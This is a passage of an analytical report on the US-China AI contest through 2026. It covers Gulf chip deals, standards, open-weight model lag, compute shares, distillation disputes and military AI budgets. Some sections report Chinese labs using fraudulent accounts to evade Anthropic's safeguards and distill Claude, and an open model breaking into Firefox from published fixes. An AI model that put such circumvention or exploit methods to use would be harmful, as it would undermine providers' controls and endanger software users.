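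Qatar got its own deal on 23 November 2026. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026), the deal allows up to 300,000 advanced chips through 2028: 100,000 for QAI, Qatar's national AI company, and 200,000 for data centres that American companies will run. The operators must control entry to the buildings and remote use of the chips, and check their customers' identities. The announcement also mentions a Qatari promise of economic exchange worth at least $1.2 trillion. This is better read as a diplomatic gesture than as a spending plan, because it is more than five times Qatar's annual economic output.

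In December 2026 G42's data-centre company finished the first two buildings of the Abu Dhabi campus (Nagraj, 2026, *UAE–US AI Campus*). They will provide 200 megawatts, only 4 percent of the planned total. Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus* adds that engineers still had to test the buildings and bring them into service. If each chip needs about 2 kilowatts, including cooling and networking, 200 megawatts could power roughly 100,000 chips.

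The full campus may never exist in its original form. Iran named it as a target, and in September the UAE was planning to replace the single site with a network of smaller, hardened ones, according to Stan (2026), *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre*, which cites Reuters. Electricity is another constraint, even in the UAE. Zanon (2026), in *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet*, calculates that the campus at full size could use a quarter as much power as the whole country uses now.

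These deals benefit Washington by keeping Huawei out of rich new markets and putting most of the chips under American management. But they also make American companies depend on Gulf rulers, who are becoming investors as well as customers. Lee (2026) reports in *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment* that funds in the region were discussing whether to join an OpenAI financing round of $20 billion to $30 billion.

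### China's offer

On 26 July 2025, three days after the American Action Plan came out, Premier Li Qiang opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai by warning that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies. China published its Global AI Governance Action Plan the same day. The plan's thirteen points support open-source cooperation, shared data, help for developing countries and a leading role for the United Nations. It also calls for the main international standards bodies to work together on AI. The plan sets out principles but has no binding duties or budget.

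Li also proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), and 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) lists Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia, Kazakhstan and Laos among the founders. WAICO is based in Shanghai, and its stated aim is to make AI "beneficial, safe and fair".

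*Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026), from China's state news agency Xinhua, overstates WAICO's novelty, because the Global Partnership on AI has brought governments together since 2020. The article mentions neither a budget nor a first project. By December 2026 WAICO had members and a headquarters but little visible record of work. It may still be useful to Beijing as a forum where China sets the agenda and the United States is absent. UN Secretary-General António Guterres gave it some legitimacy by attending the signing.

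The most useful thing China has given poorer countries is open-weight models, which its companies release mostly for commercial reasons. A university in Nairobi can download one of Alibaba's Qwen models for free and adapt it to Swahili. The university still needs chips and electricity, and its version keeps any political slant the developer trained into the original. The American government's testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), reported in September 2025 that DeepSeek's models repeated misleading Chinese government claims four times as often as the American models it tested.

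### How widely each country's models are used

The figures depend heavily on what one counts. Researchers at MIT and Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, found that Chinese developers accounted for 17.1 percent of open-model downloads in the year to August 2025 and American ones for 15.8 percent, the first time China had led. But downloads don't measure how many people use a model, and the count leaves out closed models such as ChatGPT, which had more than 800 million weekly users by October 2025.

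OpenRouter, a service that routes programmers' requests to models from many companies, has a better record of actual use. Chinese open-weight models handled about 1 percent of its traffic in late 2024 and averaged about 13 percent over the following year, with peaks near 30 percent. Its customers are mostly programmers who compare prices closely, so they probably switch models more readily than a bank or ministry would.

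Among ordinary users, the American lead was larger. RAND, an American research organisation, estimated from website visits that Chinese chatbots' share of worldwide use rose from 3 to 13 percent in the two months after DeepSeek released R1. American services had most of the rest. Microsoft, which sells a competing product, found that DeepSeek was strongest where American companies are restricted or absent, with 56 percent of the market in Belarus and 43 percent in Russia. It also estimated that use of DeepSeek in Africa was two to four times as high as in other regions.

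In 2025, the United States had most of the world's AI users and paying customers, while China had a small lead among developers who build products on free models. Sales figures leave out much of this development, because a start-up in Jakarta that runs Qwen on its own server pays Alibaba nothing.

### Who sets the standards?

A formal standard is a document that a recognised body approves, for instance on how a company should manage the risks of its AI. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), two federations of national standards bodies, write theirs for AI in a joint committee called SC 42. A proposal passes in stages:

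1. A national body proposes a project. At least two thirds of the committee's full members who vote must agree, and four or five of them, depending on the committee's size, must promise to help with the work.
2. Experts from the member countries write a draft, and the national bodies comment on it until they broadly agree.
3. The national bodies vote on the finished draft. It passes if at least two thirds of the full members voting are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against.

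If 40 countries vote, eleven can block a standard. Either the United States or China could therefore block one with ten allies, but neither can get one approved without the support of most of the other countries.

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) is a UN agency whose members are governments, though companies can take part. It approves most technical standards by consensus. Chinese companies are very active there, and the Financial Times reported in 2019 that they had shaped its proposed standards for facial recognition. These standards matter most in developing countries, which often adopt ITU standards because they have too few engineers to write their own.

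No country clearly leads in formal standards. The American standards institute runs the secretariat of SC 42, the international committee on AI standards, and Europeans do much of the drafting. China hosted the committee's first meeting in 2018 and later set a goal of helping to write more than 20 international AI standards by 2026. The number of standards a country helps write is a poor measure of its influence, though, because companies ignore many of them.

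A de facto standard arises without a vote, when so many people use a product that everyone else has to make their own work compatible with it. Nvidia's CUDA is the best example. Another is OpenAI's API format, which programs use to send requests to its models. DeepSeek copied the format so that customers could switch by changing a line or two of code. The United States leads clearly in chips and programming tools, while China has the stronger position in open-weight models, where Qwen has become a common starting point for other developers.

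Segal warns that AI companies could set technical and safety standards that pre-empt governments' own. A de facto standard does not always protect the company that created it, because customers can leave more easily once rivals copy the format. CUDA protects Nvidia much better, because no other company's chips run it as well as Nvidia's do.

Rules on safety and testing differ from both because a company that breaks them can lose access to a market. The European Union leads in setting such rules. Since August 2025, its AI Act has required companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU, wherever they are based, to document the models and publish a summary of their training data. If training a model took more than 10²⁵ operations, the law presumes that it poses a "systemic risk", and its developer must also test for serious dangers and reduce them.

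DeepSeek-V3 shows that a strong model can fall below a compute threshold. A common estimate of training compute is six operations per active parameter per token. For V3 that gives 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the European threshold. The European Commission can still place such a model in the stricter category, but it has to justify doing so.

China also has compulsory rules, but they focus on political content. The United States relies mostly on voluntary testing of frontier models, and CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute have more experience with such testing than most regulators. Europe therefore writes the most demanding rules for models that other countries build and are often better equipped to test.

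### Lock-in

A customer is locked in when leaving a supplier would cost more than it would save. Suppose a government is choosing an AI stack for its hospitals and tax offices for the next ten years. It buys an American package for $100 million a year because the Chinese alternative costs $110 million.

Five years later the Chinese supplier has cut its price to $80 million a year. Switching would save the government $20 million a year, or $100 million over the remaining five years. But its programmers have written everything for CUDA. Rewriting the software would cost $60 million, retraining staff $20 million, and running both systems during the changeover $50 million. The total of $130 million is more than the saving, so the government stays with the American supplier. That supplier can do the same calculation, and could raise its price to almost $106 million a year before switching became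 worthwhile.

The government could have protected itself at the start by spending an extra $5 million a year, or $25 million over five years, on software that runs on both kinds of chip. Suppose this had cut the cost of switching to $50 million, half of the $100 million that switching would save. The American supplier would then have to charge less than $90 million a year to keep the government as a customer, so the software would pay for itself even if the government never switched.

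The same reasoning applies if the Chinese package is cheaper at the start, because Huawei's customers would have to rewrite their software to switch to Nvidia's chips. Customers of either supplier also risk losing access to spare parts or new chips, since the supplier's government could stop sales during a dispute.

Some layers are much easier to replace than others. In November 2025 AI Singapore, a national research programme, based a new version of its Southeast Asian language model on Alibaba's Qwen, after using American models such as Meta's Llama. The switch was fairly easy because Qwen and Llama both run on Nvidia's chips. Replacing hardware was harder for G42, which had used Huawei equipment. In 2023 its chief executive said it was removing Chinese hardware to keep its American partners, and Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in the company the next year. For a country that mainly wants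 to keep its options open, the choice of chips and the software tied to them therefore matters more than the choice of model.

### The UAE, India and the European Union

The UAE is hedging by keeping useful ties with both the US and China in case either lets it down. It gave up Chinese hardware but still uses Chinese models. In September 2025 a university in Abu Dhabi, working with G42, released K2 Think, a reasoning model built on China's Qwen that runs on chips from the American company Cerebras. G42's chief executive now talks about selling AI services abroad (EconoTimes, *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services*). If that works, a customer in Africa could buy from Abu Dhabi instead of from the US or China, although Washington would still control the supply of chips.

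Malaysia tried a bolder hedge in May 2025, when a deputy minister announced a national AI system with 3,000 Huawei chips. Her office withdrew the statement a day later. The week before the announcement, American officials had warned that using Huawei's AI chips anywhere might break American export rules.

India has more room to bargain because it has many potential users. It banned TikTok and dozens of other Chinese apps in 2020, yet in January 2025 its technology minister said India would host DeepSeek's models on Indian servers. It joined Pax Silica but also belongs to BRICS, which includes China and Russia and issued its own statement on AI governance in 2025. The government subsidises more than 38,000 AI chips for Indian start-ups and researchers. Sarvam, one of the companies it supports, presented models of 30 billion and 105 billion parameters in February 2026. These models are useful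 for Indian languages but far less capable than the leading models.

In July 2025, Microsoft cut off email and other services to Nayara Energy, an Indian refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft. The EU had imposed sanctions on Nayara, but India had not. Microsoft restored the services after Nayara went to court. Segal warns that technology companies could cut weaker states off from AI models or compute in the same way during a dispute over tax or content. India is not a weak state, and a court in Delhi could hear the case, but a smaller country might have had to give in.

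The European Union regulates access to a market of 450 million people, and its members pool money for shared supercomputers. The Commission plans up to five "gigafactories" with about 100,000 advanced AI chips each. The gigafactories would reduce Europe's dependence on American cloud companies but probably increase its dependence on Nvidia. In an August 2025 trade statement, the EU said it intended to buy at least $40 billion worth of American AI chips.

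Europe's regulatory power also has limits. In November 2025, after complaints from companies and the American government, the Commission proposed delaying the AI Act's rules for high-risk uses such as hiring by up to sixteen months. A regulator can impose strict rules only while companies would rather comply than leave, and Europeans who fear falling behind in AI are reluctant to test whether companies would leave.

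Segal doubts that AI sovereignty, a country's control over its own stack, is more than a "pipe dream" for middle powers. He is probably right about the whole stack, but the UAE, India and the EU mostly want only enough of it that no supplier can dictate terms. Dependence is also sometimes mutual, since American chip companies can't do without ASML.

### Does the rest of the world have a say?

Vashistha (2026), in *America, China, and the Costs of the Bipolar AI Race*, complains that the rest of the world has little say in how AI is "built, tested, and governed". There is good evidence for this. In 2024 a UN advisory body counted seven major AI governance initiatives outside the UN and found that 118 countries took part in none of them. In 2025 researchers at Oxford found that only 32 countries had data centres specialised for AI, and that American and Chinese companies ran more than 90 percent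 of those that other organisations use.

Both powers respond to this complaint in ways that suit them. China supports a bigger role for the UN and for WAICO, where it can expect many friendly votes, but it does not let other governments decide what its laboratories build. At the UN in September 2025, an American official rejected any attempt by international bodies to control AI centrally. The United States prefers agreements with chosen partners, in which it usually has more bargaining power.

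A common argument is that two rivals are better for customers than one monopolist. When DeepSeek released R1, it charged $2.19 per million output tokens, while OpenAI charged $60 for o1. Within five months, OpenAI cut the price of o1's successor by 80 percent, and in August 2025 it released its first open-weight language models since 2019. In November it offered Indians a free year of one of its paid plans. Costs were falling anyway, but free Chinese models made it harder for American companies to keep the savings. The Gulf states and India also got better terms on chips because Washington feared they might turn to China.

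This reply is convincing about prices but much less so about bargaining power. The countries that bargain well have something the rivals want, such as gas fields, a billion customers or the only factory that makes a certain machine. Most countries have nothing comparable. A health ministry in Malawi can now download a good model for free, but it cannot make the developer test it in Chichewa before release. The European Union could demand such testing for its own languages, because losing the European market would hurt the developer.

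## 2026: how large the gap is and whether only two powers count

At the start of December 2026, the best Chinese model that anyone could download was about three months behind the best American model on sale. The gap in computing power was far wider, with China having roughly a seventh as much installed as the United States.

### How scores become months

A test score means little to someone who doesn't know the test, so analysts often convert it into time. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, uses the Progress Index, a scale on which the testing firm Artificial Analysis compares models of different generations. The method has three steps:

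1. Take the open-weight model's score.
2. Find the first day on which the public could use a closed model that scored at least as high.
3. Count the days from then to the day of the comparison.

Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Beijing start-up Moonshot AI, scores 337, a level Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 reached on 1 September. Moonshot published Kimi's weights 64 days later, on 4 November. By 3 December the gap, counted from 1 September, was 93 days, and Anthropic's newer Claude Fable 5.2 led with 368.

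The lag depends heavily on release dates because it grows by a day every day until a stronger open model comes out. It grew in November even though Kimi had not become worse. If Moonshot released a model every six months, each two months behind at launch, its lag would rise from two months to eight and then fall back to two. Other Chinese laboratories release models in between, which keeps the swings smaller. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, puts the average lag of open-weight models since January 2026 at four months on its own index.

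The lag at launch shows no steady trend. In Raschka's figures it was 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 in 2024, 130 for DeepSeek-R1 and 95 for Moonshot's Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro. Because the best closed score rises in jumps, a one-point difference in a model's score can change its measured lag by weeks.

In cybersecurity the gap is larger. In October, Barry found in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. In July, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), had estimated a gap of four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025. The two estimates come from different tests, and neither covers Kimi K3.1 Pro, so they can't show whether the gap grew over the summer.

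A six-month gap offers little protection. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe an experiment in which GLM-5.3 broke into six recent versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. The model worked out the attacks from security fixes that developers had published but users had not yet received.

### What the monthly figures leave out

Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with models they had not released. If an American company tests a model for four months before releasing it and a Chinese company tests for one month, the real gap is three months longer than the public one.

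Developers can also tune a model to well-known tests, for instance by training it on similar questions, so that its scores overstate how well it works in practice. Tests also become less useful over time. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that every benchmark suits models from a particular era and that no single set can compare all generations fairly. They think DeepSeek-R1 did almost no economically valuable work despite its scores, while GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do much of the coding that made Anthropic rich. If they are right, Chinese models have gained more in practical use than the lag in days suggests.

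The measured gap also depends on the index. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reports that Artificial Analysis gave Kimi 55 points on another of its scales at launch, behind only Claude Opus 5.5 at 58 and ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 53. By that ranking, a Chinese company had the second-best public model, at least until Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on 9 November.

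Comparing open with closed models also differs from comparing China with the United States. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind the closed leaders on 3 December, so among open models China leads by almost three months. Raschka's comparison leaves out Chinese companies' closed models, such as Alibaba's Qwen4-Max. Moonshot also began selling Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October, twelve days before it published the weights. Counted from the day sales began, Moonshot was 52 days behind at launch instead of 64.

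### Chips, power, people and robots

Customs records and production data show roughly where AI chips end up. Epoch AI estimates that since 2022 about 72 percent of the world's AI compute has gone to the United States and 10 percent to China, including the chips China makes itself. China's share is smaller when compute is counted by owner. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled chips. Each of the largest American cloud companies owned more than that.

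Both figures also leave out the foreign-owned chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Moonshot got most of its access to Nvidia chips that way, so the leading Chinese laboratories have had more computing power than either share implies.

*What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimates the computing power of one of China's largest AI data centres, in Inner Mongolia. Cottier and Bye counted and measured the cooling units in satellite images to estimate how much electricity the buildings could use, then worked out from Huawei's sales which chips were probably inside. They estimate that the site has computing power equal to about 81,000 Nvidia H100s, with a plausible range from 36,000 to 141,000. SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data centre in the world, has about fourteen times as much. Cottier and Bye expect the Chinese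 site to remain far behind until at least 2028.

Spending is similarly lopsided. Amazon said early in 2026 that it would invest about $200 billion that year, mostly in data centres but also in warehouses and satellites. Alibaba said in February 2025 that it would invest at least 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) over three years, and later said it would exceed that amount.

China does much better in other parts of the contest:

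| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Data-centre capacity, end of 2026 | 56 GW | over 24 GW |
| Electricity generated, 2024 | about 4,400 TWh | about 10,000 TWh |
| Generating capacity added, 2024 | about 50 GW | about 430 GW |
| Leading AI researchers, by place of first degree, 2022 | 18% | 47% |
| Leading AI researchers, by place of work, 2022 | 42% | 28% |
| Industrial robots installed, 2024 | about 34,000 | 295,000 |

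China has over 40 percent as much data-centre capacity as the United States but only about a seventh as much AI compute. It is short of chips, while American companies are more likely to have chips and wait for electricity. The data-centre figures cover ordinary computing as well as AI. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) tracked more than 1,000 Chinese sites to produce them, because published estimates of the country's capacity differed by a factor of fifteen.

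Yew and Wen (2026), in *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage*, think China's rapid construction of power stations could help it narrow the AI gap. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* estimates that China owns about 11 percent of the world's AI compute measured by electricity use, around twice its share measured by processing power. But Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, think export controls make it unlikely that Huawei will catch up with Nvidia by 2030.

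The figures on researchers come from MacroPolo, a former China research programme at the Paulson Institute in Chicago, which traced the careers of researchers who published at a top AI conference. The figures are old, but the share working in China had more than doubled in the three years from 2019, when it was 11 percent. TIME cites a Stanford analysis that found that more than half of the researchers behind DeepSeek's success had never left China to study or work. Losing access to American universities would hurt a laboratory like this much less than losing access to American chips.

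Public adoption looks roughly level in the two countries. China's internet registry counted 515 million users of generative AI in June 2025, about 36 percent of the population, and the Pew Research Center found that year that 34 percent of American adults had tried ChatGPT. The two surveys measured different things, so the two-point difference is not meaningful. China is clearly ahead in factories, as the International Federation of Robotics' robot installation figures in the table indicate, though most of those robots repeat fixed movements and need no advanced AI.

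### The dispute over distillation

Chinese laboratories have partly made up for their lack of chips by training their models on the output of American ones. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation, drew on more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents. In one project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, had another OpenAI model translate them, and used the resulting 10,750 examples to train a version of Alibaba's Qwen. The compute-intensive reasoning ran once, on OpenAI's computers, and the team could then reuse the results.

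In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot of using thousands of fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Says DeepSeek, MiniMax Distilled AI Models for Gains* (2026). Gizmodo's *Anthropic Says Chinese AI Companies Made Models by Illicitly Copying Its Capabilities* puts MiniMax's share at over 13 million exchanges and DeepSeek's at about 150,000.

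If the average answer were 2,000 tokens long, sixteen million exchanges would come to 32 billion tokens, about 0.2 percent of the text on which DeepSeek trained V3. Distillation on this scale can't replace the main training run or the chips it requires, but it can help a great deal near the end of training, when a model learns to reason and use tools from a fairly small number of good examples.

The American government took up the companies' complaint. In April, Michael Kratsios, President Trump's chief technology adviser, warned of campaigns to extract the abilities of American models, as Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports. In July, the administration accused Moonshot of copying Anthropic's Fable model. According to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026), Kratsios also called legitimate distillation "vital" to open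 innovation and objected only to large-scale, covert copying. In September, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the federal cybersecurity agency issued a joint warning to American companies.

China's commerce ministry said there was no evidence for the July accusation and that American companies had themselves distilled Chinese models. CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*, which translates the statement, notes that the ministry denied the practice while defending it as common in both countries. Sinocism's *Ministry of Commerce spokesperson responds to US cybersecurity advisory* (2026) records that the ministry also rejected the September warning. A foreign ministry spokesperson attributed China's progress to self-reliance, according to The Next Web's *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears*.

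The commerce ministry's best argument was that Chinese models come out very soon after American ones. By Raschka's dates, Claude Fable 5 became available around 9 June, and Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July. Five weeks is long enough to collect answers and adjust a nearly finished model, but not to train a large one from scratch. The argument doesn't help Moonshot if it had been distilling older Claude models for months, as Anthropic said in February.

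OpenAI and Anthropic began policing distillation much more aggressively in September 2026. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) then reported, citing an anonymous source, that Z.ai had missed its November date for a new flagship model partly because of the companies' safeguards. If that is right, Z.ai was probably relying on distillation, since the safeguards would be unlikely to delay it otherwise.

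It is harder to say how much distillation has narrowed the gap. An American official told Reuters that it was the main reason Chinese models had caught up, while two people familiar with Chinese developers said it was one factor alongside engineering, algorithms and data. The second account is more plausible because companies in dozens of countries can buy access to the best American models and try to distil them, but outside the United States only Chinese companies have come this close.

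### Who may use the best models

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic offers its models in China. According to Chinese researchers, both companies now put a statistical fingerprint in their models' text and give weaker answers to accounts they suspect of distillation.

The American government has less control over what Chinese laboratories release. Its voluntary safety reviews apply to closed models that companies choose to submit, and Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) quotes an AI lobbyist who said this was "never going to be the right tool" for Chinese open models. According to Just Security's *Regulate, Don’t Ban, Chinese AI Models*, officials also considered restricting Americans' use of those models by banning them from government systems or even declaring a national emergency. Many American companies use Chinese models, and nearly 200 start-ups asked the government not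 to cut off their access, according to the Chinese commerce ministry.

In July 2026 Chinese officials also met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss keeping the most advanced Chinese models from foreign users, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026). Powerful American models such as Anthropic's Mythos had increased Beijing's concern about protecting Chinese technology. Nusca (2026) reports in *China mulls limiting foreign access to advanced AI models* that the talks covered open, closed and unreleased models. Such limits would mirror recent American moves, Hsiao (2026) notes in *Beijing's rumored AI model debate signals new era of technology controls*.

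Moonshot's release of Kimi's weights in November shows that Beijing had not yet ended open releases. If it does, the gap will be harder for foreigners to judge. The lag Raschka measures will grow as Chinese laboratories stop releasing the weights of their best models, even if those models are as close to the American ones as before.

### What could widen the gap or close it

The remote-access rule of November 2026 threatens the way many Chinese laboratories get their chips. Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power, according to The Business Times. It has already dropped a planned $150 million deal to use Nvidia's Blackwell chips in Indonesia, according to Parekh's (2026) summary in *AI* of The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips*. DeepSeek researchers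 estimated in October that the gap could grow from between three and six months to nine months if they could no longer distil American models at all. That estimate predates the remote-access rule, so it may be too low.

These warnings come from people with an interest in looser rules, and from companies that have coped with chip shortages before. On 23 November Z.ai released GLM-5.4, a model with 750 billion parameters, and said a new design let it match models three or four times as large. Better designs could help within months, while new Chinese chip factories would take years.

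AI that speeds up AI research could matter more than any of these measures, and the dominance doctrine depends on it. Suppose the leader is three months ahead when its AI becomes good enough to double the speed of its research. Every further six units of progress double the speed again, where one unit is what researchers achieve in a month today. The follower gets the same speedups when its AI reaches the same levels.

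| Months since the leader's first doubling | Leader's progress | Follower's progress | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −3 | 3 |
| 3 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| 4.5 | 12 | 3 | 9 |
| 5.25 | 18 | 4.5 | 13.5 |

In a little over five months, the leader's advantage has grown from 3 units to 13.5. Yet Raschka's method would give a lag of three months in every row, because the follower is always where the leader was three months earlier. The gap in ability can therefore grow even when the lag in months stays the same.

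The lead stops compounding if something other than thinking holds research back. Suppose half of all research time goes into experiments that have to wait for chips, and AI speeds up only the other half. Even if that other half took no time, research would go only twice as fast. The gap would grow from 3 units to 6 while only the leader had the speed-up, and then stay there. But a follower with fewer chips would fall further behind, because each experiment would take it longer. In either case, a follower that could steal the leader's methods within a month would never be much more than a month behind.

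Nobody outside the labs knows which case is closer to the truth. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 on Epoch AI's general index, five points above the previous record and above the recent trend. Bogaart and colleagues say that AI's contributions to research could speed up progress, but they treat the score as a single data point.

### Is there a third power?

Very few companies outside the United States and China train models near the frontier. The main American developers are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Amazon and SpaceX's xAI. In China they include Moonshot, Z.ai, DeepSeek, Alibaba, ByteDance and MiniMax. Mistral, in France, is the best-known competitor elsewhere, but it has trailed the American and Chinese leaders. *Dror Poleg’s Data Dashboard* shows that the United States and China account for nearly all the estimated computing power behind the frontier models in Epoch AI's database.

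If the United States has 72 percent of installed compute and China 10, everyone else has about 18 percent, almost twice as much as China. But those chips are spread over many countries, and American companies own or manage a large share of them. Europe 2031 assumes that by 2031 China will have about 15 percent of the world's compute and Europe 5, so even Europe as a whole would not be a third power on that measure.

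Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea have a better claim to count as AI powers, because neither rival can build the best AI systems without TSMC's factories, ASML's machines and South Korean memory. A halt in exports from any one of these countries would hurt the United States more than any Chinese measure has so far.

Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea have little freedom to use their power over chipmaking against Washington. Taiwan relies on American weapons for its defence, and in June 2025 it put Huawei and SMIC on its own export blacklist. The Dutch company ASML makes the light source for its best machines in California. South Korean companies need American permission to bring advanced equipment into their factories in China. These countries have little choice between the two camps, but they can bargain over how strict the export controls are and how fast they take effect, which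 has mattered for ASML's older machines.

In September 2025 the Dutch government took control of Nexperia, a Chinese-owned maker of simple chips, because it feared the company would move technology out of Europe. China stopped exports from Nexperia's Chinese factory, carmakers in several countries ran short of parts, and the Dutch government suspended its order in November. A third country can start a crisis between larger powers, but it may not be able to bear the consequences for long.

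### Countries or companies

American laboratories compete with one another at least as closely as with Chinese ones. Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 166 on Epoch AI's index in October, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored eight points higher when it came out in November. The best open-weight model also trailed the best closed one by an average of eight points in 2026. An Anthropic executive deciding how long to test a new model therefore has as much reason to watch Google and OpenAI as to watch Moonshot.

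Companies' decisions also change the balance between the two countries. OpenAI and Anthropic tightened their defences against distillation to protect their businesses, which slowed Chinese laboratories within weeks. Moonshot made one of the world's best models available to any government or criminal group with enough chips to run it.

Governments can overrule companies on the things that matter most to their rivals. Washington decided whether Moonshot could rent chips in Indonesia, and Beijing can decide whether Moonshot may publish its next model. About a dozen companies are racing to build the best models, while two governments have most of the power over which foreigners may buy the chips and use the models. It makes sense to call the contest between the governments a duopoly. In the race between companies, an American company that slowed down would lose ground to other American companies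 even if every Chinese laboratory slowed down too.

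## 2026: military AI and the evidence for an arms race

The American and Chinese armed forces are both buying large amounts of AI. This is an arms race only if each side is buying more because the other is, and each might have its own reasons instead.

### Richardson's model

Between the world wars Lewis Fry Richardson, a British meteorologist and Quaker, turned this idea into a pair of equations. Let *x* be one country's stock of arms and *y* its rival's:

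d*x*/d*t* = *ky* − *ax* + *g*

d*y*/d*t* = *lx* − *by* + *h*

The left-hand sides show how fast each stock grows. The numbers *k* and *l* measure how strongly each country reacts to the other's arms, while *a* and *b* measure how much the cost of its own arms holds it back. The terms *g* and *h* cover everything else, such as old grievances or a third enemy.

If the first country adds one unit of arms, its rival eventually adds *l*/*b* units in response. The first country then adds *k*/*a* units for each of those, or *kl*/*ab* in total. As in Jervis's example of two states responding to each other's spending, the build-up levels off if each round is smaller than the last (*ab* exceeds *kl*) and grows without limit if each is larger (*kl* exceeds *ab*).

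Take *a* = *b* = 1 and *g* = *h* = 10, and let both countries start with nothing. If *k* = *l* = 0.5, growth stops when *x* = 0.5*y* + 10 and *y* = 0.5*x* + 10, which means 20 units each. If *k* = *l* = 1.2, it never stops:

| Years | Arms of each country, *k* = *l* = 0.5 | Arms of each country, *k* = *l* = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 18 | 86 |
| 10 | 20 | 319 |
| 20 | 20 | 2,680 |

Two countries that ignored each other completely, with *k* = *l* = 0 and *g* = *h* = 20, would also end up with 20 units each. The size of a build-up is therefore weak evidence of whether it is a race. Identifying a race requires evidence of how each country changes course when the other does. Richardson tested his equations on only four yearly increases in the combined military spending of the European alliances before 1914. He found that spending grew faster the higher it was, as it would in a runaway race.

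AI fits the arms-race model badly because it is hard to count. Copying an AI model costs almost nothing, and a software update can improve thousands of drones overnight. Private companies also pay for most of the research, so the cost restrains governments less.

A government can react only to what it thinks its rival has, so poor measurement is dangerous. If *k* and *l* are both 0.8, the build-up settles at 50 units each. But if each side overestimates the other's arms by half, both react as though *k* and *l* were 1.2, and the build-up grows without limit.

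### What the Pentagon is buying

In August 2023 the Pentagon launched Replicator, a plan to field thousands of cheap autonomous drones within two years. Officials said they wanted to offset China's advantage in numbers of ships, missiles and troops. DroneXL (2026) reports that Replicator struggled to meet its targets and that in late 2025 the Pentagon moved it to Special Operations Command, where it became the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group. The group received $225.9 million for fiscal 2026, and the Pentagon requested $54.6 billion for fiscal 2027, about 240 times as much.

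That figure is only a request. According to Breaking Defense (2026), most of the money depends on reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass a budget bill by simple majority. In its *DoW FY2027 Mandatory Funding Overview*, the Department of War (the administration's new name for the Pentagon) requests $350 billion in such funds. It assigns $102.5 billion of this to "next generation technology and autonomy", more than twice the sum for munitions, though the category covers much besides AI.

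In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, promised an "AI-first" strategy. He has also announced a new command for autonomous warfare, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig.

American rules permit weapons that choose their own targets. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, revised in January 2023, requires designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't require a person to approve every shot, but senior officials must review most new weapons of this kind before the armed forces can use them.

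An AI supplier that sets stricter limits on the use of its technology can lose military work. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, writes that the government barred Anthropic from military work because the company refused to help with autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. The Pentagon then recruited OpenAI and others to replace Anthropic.

### What China's army is looking for

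China publishes no budget for military AI. CSET describes a Chinese military doctrine of three overlapping phases: mechanisation, "informatisation" (the use of information technology to direct forces and aim weapons) and "intelligentisation" (the military use of AI and related technologies). Xi Jinping told the People's Liberation Army (PLA) to speed up intelligentisation in 2017, the year of the national AI plan.

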